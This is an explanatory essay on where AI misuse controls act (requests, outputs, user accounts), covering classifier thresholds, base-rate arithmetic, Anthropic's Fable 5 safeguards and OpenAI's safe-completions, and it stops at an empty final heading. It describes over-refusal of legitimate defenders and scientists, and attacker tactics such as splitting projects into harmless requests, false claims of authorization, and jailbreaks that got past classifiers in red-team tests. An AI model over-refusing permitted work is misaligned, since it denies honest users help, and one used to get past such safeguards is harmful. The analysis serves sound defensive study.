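# Should AI misuse controls target requests, outputs or the user's purpose?

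## What are the three places where a misuse control can act?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions, write code and carry out tasks for almost anyone who opens an account. Most of that help is harmless, but some people would use some of it to do damage. An AI misuse control is any measure the provider, the company that runs the model, uses to try to keep such help from them. The provider can refuse certain requests, withhold certain answers, or decide which people get which kinds of help.

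In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetence. They concede that what counts as harmful is partly a political question, so they keep to cases that large parts of society would recognise as harm.

Misuse is hard to stop because harmful projects often need only dual-use assistance, which is help that serves legitimate projects equally well. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. The user may be preparing for the Fourth of July, writing a school project or building a bomb. Such questions are common in biology and cybersecurity.

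### From request to use

Someone types a request. The model turns it into an output, which may be text, code or a series of actions on a computer. The person then uses the output, usually where the provider can't see it.

Input screening judges a request before the model answers. This can be done by a classifier, a smaller automated system that sorts requests or outputs into allowed and blocked, or by the model itself, which its developer has trained to refuse. Output screening judges what the model produces, during or after generation. The two can disagree about the same exchange, because an innocent question sometimes gets a dangerous answer and an alarming question sometimes gets a harmless one. OpenAI trained its earlier models to comply or refuse based on the user's prompt. With GPT-5, it moved towards judging the output, penalising unsafe answers in training and rewarding the most helpful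 answer that stayed within the safety rules.

The third place is the user's account. Ideally a control would act on the use itself, at the moment when someone lights the fuse or breaks into the network, but the provider is not there and has to act on the account instead. A user-level control depends on who the user is, what use they declare, or what they have done over time. Anderljung and Hazell made the same three-way division in 2023, with filters on inputs, filters on outputs, and "user restrictions" such as checking customers against lists of known scammers.

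All of this depends on the model running on the provider's own machines. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's controls, and Anderljung and Hazell note that users with that access can probably disable any safeguards that come with it. They also describe a "Misuse Chain" in which a person acquires a capability, the person misuses it, the misuse causes harm, and others respond. Screening and user-level controls act mostly on the first step, acquiring the capability. Society also has defences that AI providers don't operate. Governments can restrict physical ingredients and prosecute offenders, and platforms can slow the spread of harmful content.

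Providers usually combine controls at more than one place. OpenAI uses trained refusals, classifiers and offline detection of abuse, and Anthropic combines classifiers with access controls, safety training and offline monitoring. The dispute is about which control should prevail when they conflict, as when a request looks harmful but the user seems legitimate, or the reverse.

### Three people who need the same answer

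Three people might each give an AI assistant the code of a program that thousands of companies run on their servers, and ask it to find the flaws. One maintains the program and wants to repair it. Another is a security tester, hired by one of those companies to attack its systems and report their weaknesses. The third is a thief who wants the same company's customer records.

The correct answer for all three is the same list of flaws, with a note on how serious each one is. The maintainer uses it to write a patch, the tester to write a report, and the thief to break in.

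OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives a very similar example, noting that "find vulnerabilities in my code" may lead to responsible patching or to an attack. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about a request to scan a private codebase for common weaknesses, which could be a defender's routine check or the first step of a breach.

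Written rules can easily distinguish the three. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids users to look for vulnerabilities without the system owner's authorization, but allows security testing on systems that the user owns or has the owner's permission to test. The rule therefore permits the maintainer and the tester to look for flaws, but not the thief. But authorization depends on ownership and contracts, and neither the request nor the list of flaws can establish it.

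The user's purpose, meaning what they intend to do with the help, is even harder to act on because no control observes it directly. Linder and colleagues conclude that no one can, in general, reliably deduce a user's true intent from a request alone. *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's statement of how its model should behave, acknowledges that Claude typically cannot verify what users claim about themselves or their aims. A model can still respond to a purpose that the user states. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tests this by holding a task fixed and varying only the intent expressed in the prompt, from benign through ambiguous to malicious. Ideally a model would help fully in the first case and within limits in the other two, but current models struggle to adjust in this way. Better training may well close that gap, though malicious users could still state a benign purpose.

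One way round the problem is to stop asking about the individual. Anthropic asks Claude to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and to choose the reply that works best across all of them, so that an answer becomes a policy. The reasoning fits in a line of arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of askers who mean harm, *H* the harm that each of them would do with the answer, and *B* the benefit to each honest asker. Answering beats refusing when

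(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *H*.

With one thief among 1,000 askers, answering is the better policy unless the thief's harm is more than 999 times the benefit to an honest user. For a question about which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, answering is clearly better. Anthropic considers some other tasks so risky that Claude should decline them even if only one user in a million could use them to cause harm, and some so harmless that Claude may help even when most askers have bad intentions.

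The exercise has two weaknesses. Nobody knows *p* precisely, and the result is one decision for the whole crowd. For flaw-finding, *B* and *H* are both large, because a refusal leaves maintainers with unpatched software and an answer gives the thief a flaw to exploit. User-level controls are meant to avoid a single decision by splitting the crowd into groups, each with its own *p*.

### Identity, declared use and conduct

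A provider can't observe a user's purpose directly, so it needs other information to distinguish between users. It can use three kinds, which discussions of "knowing the user" often conflate. Verified identity is who the user is, backed by a document or an institution that vouches for them. Declared use is what the user says the help is for. Conduct over time is the record of what the user has asked for and done.

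*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) combines these in a proposal for AI tools that design proteins and other biological sequences. The proposal borrows from banking, where banks must verify their customers and then watch for suspicious transactions. A university or company would confirm who the researcher is and vouch for the proposed work, and the host of the tool would compare what the researcher generates with the declared use. Suppose a researcher developing influenza vaccines produces sequences that resemble viral proteins. The system flags them, and the work continues after a reviewer checks the declared use. If a user who declared a study of mitochondrial genomes produces similar sequences, the mismatch triggers a closer review. Output screening alone could not distinguish the two cases, because the sequences are alike.

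Each stand-in has its own weakness when applied to the three askers. The thief may have a genuine passport or even a job at a security firm. Knowing people's identities helps the provider hold them responsible, but it is only a loose guide to what they want. Identity can still determine whether a model answers. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows a prompt that the default model declines but that the same model answers for a vetted defender.

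The thief can copy the tester's declared use word for word. The declaration becomes more useful when someone checks it, for example by asking the client whether the contract exists. An unchecked declaration may count against an honest user. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied 2,390 requests from student teams who were defending live systems in a sanctioned competition. Three models from 2024 refused 21.8% of the requests that mentioned authorization and 11.6% of those that did not. Part of that difference could come from harder tasks, but when the researchers removed the mention and kept the tasks the same, refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. They suspect that the models had learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards.

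Conduct is probably the hardest of the three to fake, because the thief eventually has to ask for what the theft requires. But a record of conduct builds up only while the provider is already helping, and only if the provider can see and keep it. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) warns that the company may have less visibility into the user, the environment or the purpose when customers reach its models through other firms' platforms.

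### Decomposition and disguise

The thief has two quite different ways to defeat a control, and a defence against one may do nothing about the other.

Decomposition means dividing a harmful project into requests that each look harmless. The thief asks what one part of the code does, a few days later how another part handles unusual input, and later still for a small tool that any developer might want. He never asks for the program's flaws, and he doesn't need to lie because no single request raises suspicion. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, cite a real case in which people applied for remote jobs under fake identities and used AI models at each step of recruitment. Drafting a cover letter is an ordinary request, and the fraud against employers was visible only in the sequence of requests.

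Disguise means hiding or misstating one's identity or purpose. Here the thief asks for all the flaws at once and says the company hired him to test its systems. Anyone who reads the request sees the whole project but is wrong about who is behind it.

So decomposition hides the project from anyone who sees only one request, and disguise misrepresents who is asking. Stateful monitoring, which judges a series of linked interactions together, gives a provider some chance of reassembling a divided project. It helps much less against a false tester whose every request fits the claimed role. An identity check may expose the false tester, but not a thief who splits up the work under his own name. *Navigating Dual-Use*, from Irregular, the AI security company where most of Linder's co-authors work, also lists a changed statement of intent and a query broken into steps as separate problems.

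People can combine disguise with decomposition. A thief might spread the pieces over several accounts in different names to hide that they belong to one task. Brown and colleagues therefore assume that the defender can track each user through a stable account or identifier. Anthropic prohibits using multiple accounts to avoid detection, but it can enforce that rule only if it can tell that the accounts belong together.

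### Two kinds of error and who bears them

A control can block or flag a legitimate request or output, such as the maintainer's, which is a false positive. It can also let the thief get help, which is a missed case.

Because honest users vastly outnumber thieves, even an accurate control flags mostly honest people. Suppose one user in 1,000 is a thief, and a control flags 99% of thieves and 1% of everyone else. Among 1,000 users, it will almost certainly flag the thief, along with about ten honest people, so roughly ten flags in eleven are mistakes. A stricter control catches more thieves but also stops more honest people. Providers decide how strict to be according to how bad a missed case would be. Anthropic knowingly accepted many false positives among biologists when it released its Fable 5 model, because misuse in that field could be catastrophic.

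Three questions therefore apply to every control, wherever it acts: what can it examine, what does it miss, and whom does it burden? An overall error rate doesn't show who is burdened. In the competition that Campbell and colleagues studied, every request was legitimate, and the models refused 12.2% of them. They refused 43.8% of requests for help with strengthening a system's defences and 34.3% of requests for malware analysis, but none for log analysis. These rates are weak evidence about current assistants, because they count vague, watered-down answers as refusals and the models are now old. The uneven pattern is more credible, because defenders have to discuss attacks in order to stop them.

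Campbell and colleagues add that attackers escape this burden by using tools without safeguards. This works only to the extent that those tools are good enough for the job, which Brown and colleagues measure with "misuse uplift". This is the share of harmful tasks that an attacker completes with help from a strong model with safeguards, minus the share that a weak model without safeguards completes when asked directly. If the uplift is near zero, the thief can switch tools, and a block leaves only the maintainer and the tester without an answer. A large uplift means the thief cannot easily replace the help that a block denies him.

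## What can be judged from the request?

Input screening can use only what is in the request: its topic, the task it sets, any attached files and whatever the user says about themselves. It has no access to the user's contract, laboratory or eventual target. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026 as its most capable model for general use, is a useful example of how far a provider can get with this information. The model can find and exploit software flaws and help with advanced biology, so Anthropic added a new set of classifiers to the public version. A second version, Mythos 5, runs without some of those safeguards and is available only to vetted organisations.

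Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the classifiers react when someone requests a potentially harmful task or when the model produces something potentially harmful. Only the first is input screening. Anthropic's published rates combine both, so they overstate how often the request alone triggers the classifiers.

### How a request becomes a block

For biology, Anthropic starts with written rules on what to allow and what to safeguard, which it calls the classifier's constitution (a different document from Claude's constitution). It uses these rules to make training examples, which teach the classifier to sort new requests. When Anthropic revised the rules in the summer of 2026, it asked experts inside and outside the company for comments and added detailed exceptions for benign uses. It then made new examples, retrained the classifier and checked that harmful and dual-use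 research questions would still generally trigger it.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the model that followed in September, the company collected cybersecurity exchanges that broke its rules. (A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model.) It added variants that imitate the jailbreaks it worries about most, then kept adding attacks invented by its own automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works by itself, because they make widespread abuse possible.

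A classifier trained to detect what the rules forbid gives each new request a score, roughly an estimate of how closely it resembles the forbidden examples. The provider sets a threshold based on how much doubt it will tolerate, and any request that scores above the threshold triggers the control. Suppose a student's question about how vaccines work scores 0.2 and a request to redesign part of a virus scores 0.9. A threshold of 0.5 stops only the second request, while a threshold of 0.1 stops both.

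Fable 5.1 screens cybersecurity requests in two stages. A probe, a small detector that reads the numbers inside the model as it processes text, checks all traffic and passes on whatever looks related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines that traffic, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block.

The provider can refuse a flagged request, hold it for a person to review, or use a fallback, which means sending it to a less capable model. At launch, Fable 5's fallback was Claude Opus 4.8, and the user was notified of the switch. Silicon Canals complained that a model sold as state-of-the-art for science could not explain what a prion is without a downgrade. But the person asking loses little, since Opus 4.8 can presumably explain prions well. The thief also gets only an answer he could have had by asking Opus 4.8 directly. Fallback therefore takes away only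 what the newer model adds. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests of Fable 5.1, the classifiers were triggered so consistently that the company rates the model's performance as nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8.

Telling users when a control has weakened an answer also matters, because an honest user who doesn't know can't report the mistake and may rely on the answer. Anthropic at first didn't show users when one of Fable 5's safeguards, aimed at people developing frontier language models, had acted. Fortune (2026) reported that the company apologised and made the safeguard visible, while warning that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers.

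### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Some false positives are deliberate. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into benign, ambiguous and harmful ones. At Fable 5's launch, it classed finding vulnerabilities as ambiguous and building a chain of working exploits as harmful, and the classifiers were meant to stop both. They were also meant to stop requests that are probably benign but have a small chance of being harmful, which Anthropic calls the safety margin. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

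A classifier can leave a safety margin by blocking some harmless requests out of caution. The margin allows for the classifier's mistakes. If the threshold sat exactly where danger begins, any harmful request that scored slightly too low would get through. The margin also helps against jailbreaks, many of which unlock only one narrow behaviour. With a wide margin, that behaviour is likely to be one of the harmless ones.

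Within weeks, Amazon researchers reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards, which also prompted a short-lived US export order. Anthropic judged that the technique reached only routine defensive work within the safeguards' safety margin, but it trained a new classifier anyway. The classifier stops the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

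In biology, the margin covered nearly the whole subject. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It said it went further because it worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with risky research, and because its models had become better at real scientific tasks. In one test, models of this class, with no training for the task, predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell better than specialised protein models did. Gene therapy depends on that skill, but someone designing a dangerous virus could also use it.

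Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average at launch. In Anthropic's own tests, the August revision cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Reports of Fable 5.1's improvement in cybersecurity differ. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports 60% fewer false positives, whereas Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports roughly 60% fewer interventions per session, and only for some users. Axios also reports 85% fewer biology interventions, but this is probably the August improvement again, since the system card says that Fable 5.1 launched with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

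These percentages compare earlier versions with one another and give no error rate for Fable 5.2, which came out in November. The design is still in use, though. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on the public version and more open access for organisations that apply. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the safeguards are still the only difference between Fable and Mythos.

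### Why most flags are wrong

Harmful requests are probably far rarer than in the earlier example, where one user in 1,000 was a thief. Suppose that a provider receives 1,000,000 requests, that 100 of them have a harmful purpose, and that the screen catches 95% of those, or 95 requests. The number of legitimate requests it also flags depends on its false-positive rate, the share of legitimate requests that trigger it.

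| False-positive rate | Harmful requests flagged | Legitimate requests flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | about 1 in 106 |
| 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 | about 1 in 12 |
| 0.05% | 95 | about 500 | about 1 in 6 |
| 0.01% | 95 | about 100 | about 1 in 2 |

In general, if *h* is the share of requests that are harmful, *c* the share of those that the screen catches, and *f* the false-positive rate, then

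share of flags that are right = *hc* / (*hc* + (1 − *h*) × *f*).

When harmful requests are rare, the false-positive rate largely determines what share of flags are correct. If 100 out of about a million requests were harmful, a screen that caught all 100 but had a 1% false-positive rate would be right in only about one of every 101 flags.

Screening in two stages can lower *f*, the share of legitimate requests that are wrongly flagged. If a probe passes 2% of legitimate requests to a second classifier, which flags 5% of those, the combined rate is 0.1%, so neither stage has to be especially precise. But a harmful request gets through if either stage misses it, so the probe has to err toward passing requests to the second classifier.

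The table also helps show how a provider should respond to a flag. At a 1% false-positive rate, suspending every flagged account would punish about 105 honest people for each harmful one, and human review would mean reading 10,094 requests. At 0.05%, that number falls to about 595, which a small team could manage. Fallback does so little harm to honest users that a provider can apply it even when nearly every flag is wrong, which makes a wide safety margin tolerable.

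Fable 5's launch figure is consistent with this. If safeguards triggered in 5% of a million sessions, and 100 of the million were harmful, at most one flagged session in 500 was harmful. With 1,000 harmful sessions, it would be at most one in 50. So nearly all of the fallbacks that disappeared in August must have affected honest users. For the same reason, it makes little difference whether the 60% for Fable 5.1 refers to interventions or to false positives.

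But a drop in the number of flags is almost no evidence about missed cases. The revised screen could let through half of the harmful requests, and the total number of flags would barely change. Providers have to test for missed cases separately, on examples they already know to be harmful. Fable 5.1's classifiers got the maximum score on Anthropic's own test of this kind for cybersecurity. That result is reassuring about familiar requests, but it is weaker evidence that the classifiers would catch new ones written by an inventive attacker.

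### One reply for everyone who sends the same words

Imagining 1,000 users sending the same request, an exercise from Claude's constitution, is useful for a model that can also ask questions and weigh context. A classifier that sees only the request must treat all those users alike, because identical requests get identical scores. Every threshold is therefore a policy towards everyone who might send that request.

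The earlier comparison of benefit and harm assumed that the choice was between answering and refusing. Fallback adds a third option. Keep *p*, *B* and *H* as before for the strong model's answer, and let *b* and *h* be the benefit and the harm of the weaker model's. Falling back beats answering when

*p* × (*H* − *h*) > (1 − *p*) × (*B* − *b*).

For the prion question, *b* is almost as large as *B*, so the user loses very little from a needless fallback. For a scientist designing a new drug, the difference between *b* and *B* may be the whole value of the stronger model.

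The maintainer, the security tester and the thief might each submit the same program and ask for its flaws. Under the rules at Fable 5's launch, this request was ambiguous, so all three requests should have fallen back to the weaker model. Fable 5.1 instead lets anyone look for vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which programmers write software, but blocks the search in compiled binaries, the form in which software usually reaches its users. Anthropic reasons that people with the source code are more often defenders, while attackers often have only the binary.

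This is a sensible generalisation about large groups of people, and it uses something the request does contain, but it doesn't separate the maintainer, the tester and the thief. All three have the source code, so a rule that was meant to stop them all in June was meant to help them all in September, including the thief. If the tester's client supplies only a compiled program, the tester loses the stronger model's help despite having a valid contract. Anthropic accepts that some people have innocent reasons to examine compiled programs.

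A screen can do better by blocking a later step. Fable 5.1's classifiers aim to block work that helps attackers more than defenders. Once the maintainer has the list of flaws, he needs only a patch, but the thief still has to turn a flaw into a break-in, and the classifiers should stop him at that step. The tester is again hard to classify, because clients often want proof that a flaw can be exploited.

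In some biology cases, one bad sender may outweigh a great many good ones. Suppose that a million people ask the same question about a dangerous virus and that a good answer is worth $50 to each honest one, or about $50 million in all. One sender wants to cause an outbreak that would do $1 trillion of damage. If the answer raises his chance of success by one in 10,000, the expected harm is $100 million and the provider should withhold it, but if the increase is one in 100,000, the expected harm is $10 million and the provider should answer. Nobody can measure that probability to within a factor of ten, so even though a provider can use the policy argument to decide which quantities to compare, the decision depends on a guess where the stakes are highest.

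Senders also adapt to the policy. Once people learn that a certain kind of request gets through, those with harmful purposes have a reason to imitate it. A threshold that suits current senders may therefore become too permissive, so the provider has to keep re-estimating *p*.

### Which honest users lose

The burden can be very uneven even if the average is under 5% of sessions. Most people never ask about virology or malware, while a specialist may do so in every session. At launch, SC Media relayed complaints that Fable 5 balked at anything even tangentially related to cybersecurity, including reading a blog post. The security veteran Matt Suiche said the words "write secure code" were enough to trigger the safeguards. Silicon Canals reported that Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, called them "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

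These are anecdotes, but independent tests support them. *GPQA Diamond* is a set of graduate-level science questions with no harmful purpose. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that safeguards lowered Fable 5's score on these questions from 93.18% to 55.56%. The lower figure probably counts blocked questions as wrong, because Opus 4.8 could have answered many of them. If so, the classifiers blocked about four questions in ten.

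The same article gives a rough indication of how much performance drops when the weaker model takes over. On *Agents' Last Exam*, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 handled itself and 17.6% on tasks diverted to Opus 4.8. The overall rate of 22.0% implies that about 15% of tasks were diverted. The two groups may differ in difficulty, so the five-point gap is only a rough measure of the loss.

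The classifiers seem to cause most of this trouble. The student defenders whom Campbell and colleagues studied got refusals from the models themselves, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 reports very low rates of needless refusal by the model on ordinary sensitive topics. It also describes the new classifiers as triggering on *topics* related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. A topic is much easier to recognise than a purpose, but honest professionals work on the same topics as the people the classifiers are meant to stop.

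Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer defensive cybersecurity sessions than Fable 5, though still more than Anthropic's less capable Opus 5. To compare them, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity traffic from two older models and had a language model pick out the sessions that were purely defensive, such as patching known flaws or responding to a break-in. The sample may understate how often defenders are blocked, because it would not include people who had already given up on using Claude for security work.

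Published false-positive figures can also understate how often controls block legitimate requests. The system card for Fable 5.1 counts as false positives only the uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". The rules deliberately cover virology, so Anthropic would not count a vaccine researcher's blocked virology question as an error, even though the request is legitimate.

August's revision mostly helped people whose requests were acceptable under that definition. Patients can ask about lab results and symptoms, students can study biology, and clinicians get more support. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Its example is captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components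 of snake venom. Better training can teach a classifier to distinguish a question about a blood test from one about a toxin, but if a drug developer and a poisoner ask the same question about a toxin, the classifier can't tell them apart from the request alone.

Anthropic defends the broad screen on the grounds that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed general access to Fable 5 by weeks or months. This argument is stronger than it may seem to a frustrated biologist, who would have been using Opus 4.8 anyway had Anthropic waited, and who gained from the early release for work outside the blocked fields. The narrower biology classifier arrived about two months after the launch, which is consistent with Anthropic's estimate.

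But this defence rests on the company's own estimate of the delay, and it justifies a broad screen only while a better one is being developed. Customers may not wait that long. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. For virologists and drug developers, a better classifier would not be enough, because their requests are the ones it is supposed to catch. Anthropic's plan for them is trusted access, a programme that relaxes safeguards for vetted users and depends on information that no request contains.

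## What does checking the output add?

A question about a virus may lead to a textbook paragraph or a laboratory procedure. A classifier that has only the question must predict which. Output screening removes the need for that prediction by checking the answer itself.

Providers can either use a separate classifier to check the answer and cut it off, as in Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, or train the model to write a different answer, as in OpenAI's safe-completions.

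### Stopping an answer midway

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and most assistants show the text as it appears. An output classifier therefore has to check the answer while the model is still writing it. It rescores the text so far after every few tokens, and if the score crosses the threshold, the system stops the model. Suppose someone asks about a historical poisoning. The paragraphs about the victims and the trial score close to zero, so the answer continues. If the model then starts to describe how to make the poison, the score rises past the threshold and the system stops the answer there.

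Such a classifier is awkward to train because each training example has a single label, harmful or harmless, for the whole exchange. If two answers open with the same harmless paragraph and only one then turns dangerous, ordinary training would push the score for the shared paragraph towards 0.5, halfway between safe and dangerous.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe how Anthropic dealt with this when training a probe. They average the probe's raw score over 16 tokens, so that one odd word can't end an answer. They then weight each position *t* in the answer by

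*w*(*t*) = exp(*z*(*t*)/τ) / Σ exp(*z*/τ),

where *z*(*t*) is the averaged score at that position, the sum runs over all positions, and τ, which they set to 1, controls how sharply the weights differ. A position that scores +3 counts about 400 times as much as one that scores −3. The harmless opening of a dangerous answer therefore has almost no effect on training, while a confident alarm in a harmless answer counts as a serious mistake. It should, since a single false alarm cuts off everything that would have followed.

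Stopping an answer partway protects less than never starting it, because the user keeps whatever the system has already displayed. When the researchers tested classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, they counted an attack as defeated if the classifier flagged it at any point. They acknowledge that this may understate how often attacks succeed.

### From two checks to one

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version of the system, which had one classifier for the request and another for the answer. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from written rules, the method it later used for Fable 5. The 2025 rules allowed recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas.

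Anthropic then tried 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The classifiers reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Computing costs rose by 23.7%.

Artificial prompts don't adapt to a defence as people do, so Anthropic also used red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses for the developer. The main danger was a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most or all of the forbidden questions in a field. In tests of an early prototype, 183 participants spent over 3,000 hours without finding one, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In a public test in February 2025, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking a guarded model. For five days nobody got past all eight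 forbidden questions. Then four people did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. An automatic grader told them at once whether an answer was detailed enough, which gave them an advantage over real attackers, who would have to find out in the laboratory.

Part of the weakness came from judging the request and the answer separately. An answer that looks harmless by itself may be dangerous when read with the request. In January 2026, Anthropic's researchers presented an exchange classifier, which assesses the request first and then, as the model writes its answer, assesses the two together.

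Running a large classifier on every exchange takes a lot of compute, so they also tried a first stage that uses less compute and passes on only suspicious exchanges. The final design uses a probe for that stage, much as Fable 5.1 does for cybersecurity. The table compares the four designs, all aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A serious breach is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

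| Design | Attack attempts | Serious breaches | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output checks | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Exchange classifiers in two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Testers spent over 1,700 hours on the final design and found no universal jailbreak. Its rate of serious breaches per attempt is just over a quarter of the first design's, but the numbers of breaches are tiny. If the final design were no better than the first, there would still be about a one-in-nine chance of finding one breach or none in 198,000 attempts. Pooling the three designs that read the request and output together gives stronger evidence for that approach. They had 8 breaches in 993,000 attempts, less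 than half the rate of the separate checks.

Even that comparison is rough, because the designs protected different models and the questions and rewards changed between tests. The paid testers' results also don't show the most an attacker could achieve. They found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage design without a probe, but experts outside the reward programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

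The saving in computation is much clearer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final design adds roughly 1% to the computation required. The probe reuses numbers that the model computes anyway, and it passed only about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. The probe and the classifier also tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more attacks than either alone.

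The same article reports an 87% drop in refusals of harmless requests, from 0.38% for the original system to 0.05%. This probably overstates the new design's improvement, because Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the separate checks refused only 0.073% of real traffic. Compared with that version, the final design cut refusals by about a third, and it refused slightly more than the two designs in between. The 0.05% comes from a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and includes every flag, correct or not, so the false-positive rate should be no higher.

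Fable 5's safeguards triggered in up to 5% of sessions, a hundred times that figure. A session can contain many requests, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable, but Fable 5's far broader rules probably explain much of the difference. Reading the answer can correct mistakes about what the rules forbid, but it doesn't help scientists whose legitimate work the rules cover. Scientists may bear more of the burden even under narrow rules, since the probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

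### Training the model to leave out the dangerous part

A classifier can stop an answer but can't improve it. The model that writes the answer can leave out the dangerous details and keep the rest. In August 2025 OpenAI described a training method, safe-completion, that teaches models to do this. The researchers wanted to fix a weakness in o3, an earlier model trained to either comply or refuse. They gave o3 two versions of a technical question about igniting fireworks, both asking for the same information. It answered one in full and refused the other, which sounded slightly more sinister. GPT-5, trained with the new method, left out the figures even when the question sounded innocent. It suggested safety standards and the manufacturer's data sheets instead, and offered a calculation template without numbers.

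In the first stage of training, a model given the written safety policy produces example answers. Each example either answers the request fully, gives general guidance without operational detail, or declines and suggests an alternative. In the second stage, the model being trained learns to produce the same answers without being given the policy.

In the second stage, it writes its own answers and receives a reward for each:

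reward = *h* × *s*,

where *h* is how helpful the answer is and *s* how safe, both between 0 and 1. Suppose that full instructions for something dangerous score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a general overview scores 0.6 and 1. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the overview.

OpenAI describes the aim as maximum helpfulness strictly within the safety policy, but multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores enforces the policy less strictly than that. A fully helpful answer (*h* = 1) that breaks the policy slightly (*s* = 0.7) would earn 0.7, more than the overview. The reward therefore deters severe violations far more than mild ones.

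OpenAI also changed the policy itself. Previously, a model refused if the user seemed to want advice on wrongdoing. Now it should withhold an answer that would make a harmful act materially easier. For instance, it may describe in broad terms how car thieves work, but not give a usable method. If a user states a bad purpose, such as wanting to blow up a building, the model should still refuse even general information that the policy otherwise allows. OpenAI describes no rule that allows more detail for a good purpose.

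The company tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic and had another model grade the answers. It compared GPT-5 with o3, and then two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. The second comparison is better evidence about the method, because GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways.

In that controlled comparison, safe-completion made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on harmless and malicious ones. Helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a four-point scale. But a flat refusal gets the lowest mark by definition, so any refusal that adds safety advice or an alternative scores higher. Helpfulness rose only a little on harmless and dual-use prompts, the kinds most honest users send.

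The remaining unsafe answers were less harmful, as one would expect from the reward. On 620 prompts about dangerous biology, graders rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. In the controlled comparison, the two models were equally safe on these prompts, and the safe-completion model was about half a point more helpful.

Human reviewers judged answers to 2,000 prompts without seeing OpenAI's policy and broadly agreed with the automatic grades. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of cases and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. The prompts ranged from harmless to malicious, so these figures don't show how much of the benefit went to honest users.

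*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that also treats safety as producing safe, informative answers. Its own method does not change when a model refuses, but makes the refusals more constructive.

OpenAI's current Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, considers both the consequences of a model's actions and people's intentions. The company announced this revised version in October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. Neither requirement depends on whether the user means well. But under a new subsection, the model should also use conversations, memories and other context to understand people's intentions.

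So the Spec doesn't replace judgements about the user with judgements about the output. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found the absolute prohibitions unchanged. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new text.

### When honest users need the dangerous part

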